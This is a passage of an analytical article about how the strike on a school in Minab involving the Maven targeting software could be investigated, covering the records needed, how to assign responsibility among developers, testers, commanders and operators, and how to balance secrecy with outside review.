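By over-reliance on AI, the officials mean that some staff expected warnings from Maven. They also say that preparing target lists took several minutes with Maven, instead of hours. Neither point shows that an AI model chose the school. Truthout refers to reports that service members used AI to help select it. But Maven also stores and displays targets proposed by people, so a site could be in Maven without a model having picked it.

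Much of the reporting also goes back to the same few unnamed officials, so its repetition in several outlets adds little confirmation. Internal records could answer most of the open questions:

| Question | What is public | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what recommended the site? | It went into Maven and emerged as a first-day target | Log of each person or model that added, ranked or recommended it |
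| Did Maven give any warning? | Some staff expected it to flag old data | Alerts for the site, and the software's settings |
| What did reviewers know? | The database entry was out of date | Saved copies of their screens, with image dates |
| How carefully did they check? | List preparation took minutes | Times and reasons for each decision |
| Could anyone have stopped the second missile? | Accounts of the timing differ | Launch times and surveillance video |

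On the last question, a photo caption in the Fox News report puts two strikes about 40 minutes apart. But a munitions specialist quoted in Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* thought the school and the compound were hit almost simultaneously. If there was a long gap, investigators should ask who was watching the site and whether they could have called off the second attack.

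The commander's remark about having no means to corroborate such reports is hard to accept in this case. Within days of the strike, Reuters journalists had consulted satellite images and archived copies of the school's website. These sources showed that a school stood beside the compound, although they could not confirm the death toll.

### Assigning responsibility

An investigator first needs to know what each person or company had agreed to do. Palantir denies responsibility for the data in Maven. Two people familiar with its contracts told the Los Angeles Times that the government has primary responsibility for data quality, but that users' understanding of such tools often differs from what the contract says. The investigator therefore needs the training slides and user manuals as well as the contract. If an instructor told analysts that Maven would catch old records, they had a reason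 to rely on it to do so.

The investigator can then ask different questions of each party:

- Did the developer build what the contract required and disclose the known limits?
- Did the testers include out-of-date records, and did they report what happened?
- Did the commander know the test results, and set a pace at which staff could check targets?
- Did the operator have recent information, enough time and a real chance to refuse?

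Replaying the nomination helps to separate these causes, even if nobody can explain the model's inner workings. Investigators restore the exact model version, inputs and memory, then change one thing. They need the original version because a replay on any other shows only what a different system would have done. If the software puts a site on the first-day list in 95 of 100 replays with the old record but in only three of 100 with a corrected one, the record was the main cause. If the site still appears 90 times after the correction, the record's contents have little effect on the result, and the investigator should turn to the developer and the testers.

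Several parties may share responsibility. The officials describe Minab as an accumulation of small decisions, and in such cases each participant can plausibly blame someone else. Naming an owner for every record in advance makes it harder to shift blame, but it could also create scapegoats. An analyst who owns 10,000 entries and must check them all every year has about ten minutes for each. If an entry is wrong, the investigator should also question whoever set that workload.

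### Secrecy and the burden on units

Armed forces have good reasons to keep these records secret. A log of nominations could expose an informant or show an enemy which decoys fool the software. Units in combat also have little time for paperwork.

Automatic recording reduces the second problem. If each nomination came with 100 megabytes of images and text, 1,000 nominations would take up 100 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Finding out what happened after each strike takes far more work. At three working days per strike, 390 investigations would take 1,170 working days, or about 12 weeks for 20 investigators. The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams now have fewer than 20 people in total, which is a small staff for a force that can hit 1,000 targets in a day.

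A force can protect its secrets without investigating itself. Security-cleared investigators from outside the command concerned could read the complete logs and interview staff. They could then publish the number of wrongful strikes, the causes and the remedies without revealing sources or technical details. Legislators could read the full report in a closed session. The Minab investigation meets part of this standard because the general in charge comes from outside CENTCOM. But CENTCOM's commander ordered it, and the Pentagon controls when anyone else sees the result.

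A case that did not involve AI illustrates the risk. After an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait on 1 March, an Army review initiated by the command responsible for Army forces in the region concluded that "every effort" had been made to protect them. *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'*, an Associated Press story published by WSOC-TV, reports that sworn statements in the same file often contradict that conclusion. Several soldiers said they had tried and failed to get a counter-drone system. The contradiction became public because the Associated Press obtained a copy of the heavily redacted report of nearly 400 pages, which the Army has not released. Outside investigators should therefore receive the original evidence as well as the conclusions.

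Legislators can also set deadlines. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee its final report on the Minab strike within 30 days of completion. But officials could delay the report indefinitely by describing the investigation as unfinished. A deadline that ran from the date of the strike, with an interim report if the investigation wasn't finished, would be harder to evade.
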